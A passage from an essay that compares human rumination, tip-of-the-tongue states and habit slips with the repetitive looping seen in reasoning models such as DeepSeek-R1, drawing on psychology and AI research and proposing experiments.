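Changes in mood didn't account for the difference. To the researchers' surprise, abstract thinking was also worse for pupils with few symptoms, whereas studies of adults had found harm only in people who were already low or depressed. The experiment had no untrained group, so it can't show whether concrete thinking helped or abstract thinking did harm. The main scorer also knew which group each pupil was in, although a second scorer who didn't know marked a fifth of the answers and closely agreed.

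*Concrete vs. Abstract Processing in Repetitive Negative Thinking* reports that people who thought concretely had a smaller emotional reaction than those who thought abstractly, but its results on shifting attention only partly fit the theory.

A similar experiment would be easy to run on models. After a failed attempt, researchers could ask for a general explanation of the failure in half the runs, and for the first line that might be wrong in the other half. Asking for the line would probably help more, because rejecting an early wrong step also rules out other attempts that start the same way, a benefit unrelated to mood. In the receipt example, asking which line is wrong could lead to the missing carry, while "Maybe I should go more slowly" doesn't identify a step to check.

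Recent work has moved towards defining rumination by its form. *Repetitive negative thinking as a transdiagnostic bridge between childhood trauma and depression*, a review, treats it as part of a wider style of thinking that occurs in several disorders. People with this style repeatedly examine negative experiences and their causes without necessarily resolving anything. A definition based on form makes the comparison with models easier, because a sum can lead to repetition without progress just as a broken friendship can. But the definition still requires the thoughts to be negative and hard to control, and a sum such as 47 + 38 has no negative content.

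### What counts as rumination in DeepSeek-R1

In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) used "rumination" for a pattern in DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, comparing it to a cow bringing up cud it has already chewed. They divided each reasoning trace into stages. The model first restates the problem and works out an initial answer, then goes through "reconstruction cycles", in which it reconsiders something, before settling on a final answer. A cycle can try a new approach or abandon one. They call a cycle rumination when it goes back over an approach or assumption the model has already examined. With GPT-4o's help, they labelled 400 traces from four kinds of task this way.

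In one example, eight people sit around a table, and three of them, Pierre, Rosa and Thomas, want to sit together. The model has to count the possible arrangements, treating rotations as the same. It begins by treating the three friends as one block. That leaves six units to arrange in a circle and six possible orders within the block:

(6 − 1)! × 3! = 120 × 6 = 720

This is correct, but the model then checks the answer by fixing Pierre's seat, apparently with Rosa and Thomas on either side of him, and gets 2 × 120 = 240. This omits the arrangements where Pierre sits at one end of the three. There are 240 of these for each end, and adding them brings the total back to 720. The model doesn't identify the omission. In cycle 13 it gets 240 again and returns to the question of which answer is right, and by cycle 20 it has a third answer, 480.

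To measure repetition across many traces, Marjanović and colleagues counted the share of five-word sequences that repeat. They also measured how varied the words were:

diversity = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w) / log₂ N

N is the number of words in the trace, and p(w) is the share of those words that are w. Diversity is 1 if every word is different and 0 if the trace repeats a single word. On harder maths problems, DeepSeek-R1 repeated more sequences and used less varied words.

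Length could explain part of this result. A text of 64 words, all different, has a diversity of log₂ 64 / log₂ 64 = 1. A text of 4,096 words that uses the same 64 words equally often scores 6/12 = 0.5. All long texts reuse common words, so a longer trace tends to score lower even if its reasoning never goes in circles, and harder problems often produce longer traces. However, when Marjanović and colleagues compared the four kinds of task, the ones with longer reasoning didn't consistently have more repetition.

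Neither measure distinguishes useless repeats from useful ones. Marjanović and colleagues accept that moderate rumination may work as a check. They also found that accuracy on each problem was highest within a range of reasoning lengths and fell beyond it, though the drop may simply reflect harder attempts running longer.

The researchers base their comparison on earlier research, which found that people solving problems monitor their confidence and use it to decide whether to change their plan. DeepSeek-R1 writes that it is confident but then rechecks the same assumption, so the researchers doubt that these remarks reflect real monitoring. They also warn against reading too much into any human-like pattern, because DeepSeek's developers heavily filtered the model's training data and had people correct some of it.

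Researchers have given other psychological terms similarly narrow meanings. *Revisiting Overthinking in Long Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Doubt* (2025) classifies a trace as self-doubting if it is unnecessarily long and contains repeated checks of information that is already correct. Fan and colleagues also use "self-doubt" for redundant reasoning about questions with a missing premise. Both uses describe the text, and neither study tests whether a model feels unsure of itself.

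### A point-by-point comparison

Two experiments come fairly close to comparing people and models directly. Marjanović and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 sentences that people find hard to read, such as ones that readers tend to misinterpret at first. The model wrote more about these than about simple sentences, which resembles the difficulty people have, but it also wrote long, looping passages about some of the simple ones. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that people didn't dwell on unanswerable questions the way reasoning models did, but those people had no personal stake in the questions and so had little reason to ruminate.

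The rest of the comparison has to draw on separate studies of people and models:

| Point | Human rumination | Model spirals |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Low mood or a blocked goal | A hard step, a missing fact, an impossible task or a stored wrong answer |
| Content | Usually the self, one's feelings or a personal goal | Usually the task, occasionally self-criticism |
| What sustains it | Mood and thoughts that worsen each other, or a goal the person won't drop | Repeated text in the input, with the same problem and weights |
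| Awareness of being stuck | Conscious thoughts, though habitual ones can start without awareness | Models sometimes write that they are looping and continue |
| Effect on performance | Abstract thinking impairs problem solving, concrete thinking can help | Some rechecking helps, long repetition uses up the tokens |
| What ends it | Reaching the goal or giving it up | An answer, a new instruction, the token limit or a fresh context |

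The triggers overlap most under Martin and Tesser's blocked-goal account, in which the conflict is between where a person is and where they want to be. Hu and colleagues describe research that adds another possible trigger, a conflict between a model's quick first answer and its later reasoning. A model switching between two answers could stop by choosing either, but a person who wants a job can't get one just by changing what they believe.

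People also ruminate about tasks, so the difference in content is smaller than it seems. Ciarocco and colleagues set out to show that task-focused rumination might benefit people, hoping to steer chronic ruminators towards a healthier kind. Their work may match most spirals more closely than the research on depression does. But a person who keeps thinking about a failed task may also worry about what the failure implies about them, and most spirals show no sign of this.

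Human rumination and a model's repeated failed reasoning both sustain themselves. In people, a bad mood can outlast any one thought and bring on the next. In a model, the clearest link between attempts is the text of the earlier ones, so removing that text should end the cycle. Anthropic's researchers found no lasting mood in Claude that could play the same role as a person's.

A fresh context doesn't remove a model's tendency to loop. OpenThinker-3 1.5B kept looping on hard AIME problems, although each attempt began without the text of the others. People's tendency to ruminate is also fairly stable. In the study by Treynor and colleagues, brooding scores from interviews a year apart correlated at 0.62. *Efficacy of cognitive behavioral therapy in treating repetitive negative thinking* cites evidence that people with repetitive negative thinking are more likely to relapse after therapy for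 depression.

People and models may be more alike in awareness. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) tested distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, most of which could identify uninformative or irrelevant thoughts as unhelpful with high accuracy. But when the researchers inserted such thoughts into the models' own reasoning, the models often failed to recover, and larger models were more likely to carry on from a short irrelevant thought. Many people have followed a line of thought they knew was useless. However, the two tests used different prompts, so a model that could have rejected the thought when asked may never have assessed it while solving the problem.

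Rumination therefore describes the outward pattern of many restating loops reasonably well, especially where a model can't reach a goal and doesn't drop it. Response styles theory explains these loops poorly because its central cause is low mood. The blocked-goal account does better, and it makes the testable prediction that models should retry less if they have an acceptable way to give up the goal. Models do abstain more often when a prompt offers that option, but mentioning the option may be enough to cause this, even if the model has nothing like a human goal.

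### Words on the tip of the tongue

Other human failures may explain particular cases better than rumination does. When a word is on the tip of the tongue, a person feels sure of knowing it but can't say it. The usual explanation is that the person has retrieved the word's meaning and grammar but not all of its sound. A wrong word may keep coming to mind, such as "oblong" instead of "obsidian". This resembles the seahorse case, in which the model seems to build the meaning of a seahorse emoji but then produces a different emoji.

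Tip-of-the-tongue states tend to recur. *Phonological Interlopers Tend to Repeat When Tip-of-the-Tongue States Repeat* (Oliver and Humphreys, 2019) describes earlier work, including a 2008 study by Warriner and Humphreys, in which people given longer to struggle for a word were more likely to get stuck on it again. A hint about the word's sound helped them find it and avoid getting stuck later, but a hint about its meaning didn't. The explanation is that struggling strengthens the wrong connection, while finding the word strengthens the right one.

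Oliver and Humphreys then gave 40 students the same definitions of rare words twice, a week apart, and had them think aloud for 15 seconds when they were stuck. When a word was on the tip of the tongue both times, the same information came up again in 26% of cases, compared with 13% when the student didn't know the word either time. The recurring information was also more often related to the word's sound (59% compared with 12%). Oliver and Humphreys compare this to a network that settles on a partly correct pattern and can't leave it.

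A chat doesn't change a model's weights, so a long struggle with the seahorse emoji shouldn't make the model more likely to fail in a new chat. More basically, the emoji the model is looking for doesn't exist, unlike the word a person is trying to remember. *The Relationship Between the Phonological Processing Network and the Tip-of-the-Tongue Phenomenon* describes one theory, the blocking hypothesis, in which similar-sounding words get in the way of the right one. Banning the fish emoji wouldn't let the model produce a seahorse, as it should if the fish were only blocking it. The model would just produce the dolphin or some other emoji.

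The comparison could still be useful where a model may know something but can't produce it, as with the episode title that Gemma 4 31B kept correcting. Researchers could supply the first token of the title, much like giving a person the first sound of a word. If the model then completed the title reliably, it probably knew the title but had trouble retrieving it. If it didn't, it may never have known the title well enough.

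### Familiar methods and habits

People also get stuck because they keep using a method that has worked before, even when another would be better. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect. In a common demonstration, people have to measure out 100 units of water using jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units. They can do this by filling the second jar, then pouring from it to fill the first jar once and the third twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3). After several problems that need this method, many people try it on a problem where it doesn't work, and miss a simple subtraction that does.

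DeepSeek-R1's repeated return to fixing one person's seat looks a little like the Einstellung effect, as does the finding in *Contextual Drag* that models shown a wrong attempt wrote new answers with a similar structure. But the attempts in that study had failed, whereas the Einstellung effect comes from earlier success. A fairer test would give a model several solved examples, then a problem on which a particular method fails. In half the runs, all the examples would use that method, and in the other half they would use different methods. If models resemble people, they should restart with the failed method more often when all the examples used it. The Einstellung effect might explain some repeated derivations, but not the receipt, where the method is right and the addition is wrong.

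Slips of habit are a better match for answer thrashing. In January, people often write the old year on a form even though they know the new one. They may correct it and make the same slip on the next form. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out 24 but kept writing the 48 that it had probably learned in training. The comparison may also fit the variable names that Mythos Preview kept writing.

This parallel can be tested, because a habit should depend on familiar surroundings. Researchers could reword the triangle problem and rename its points without changing the mathematics. If the habit explanation is right, the model should then write 48 less often, even if the new version is just as difficult. They could also keep the familiar wording but change a number so that the answer is neither 24 nor 48. The model should then still sometimes write 48. *ReverseMath* already provides some evidence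 for this, because models sometimes gave the old answers to altered problems.
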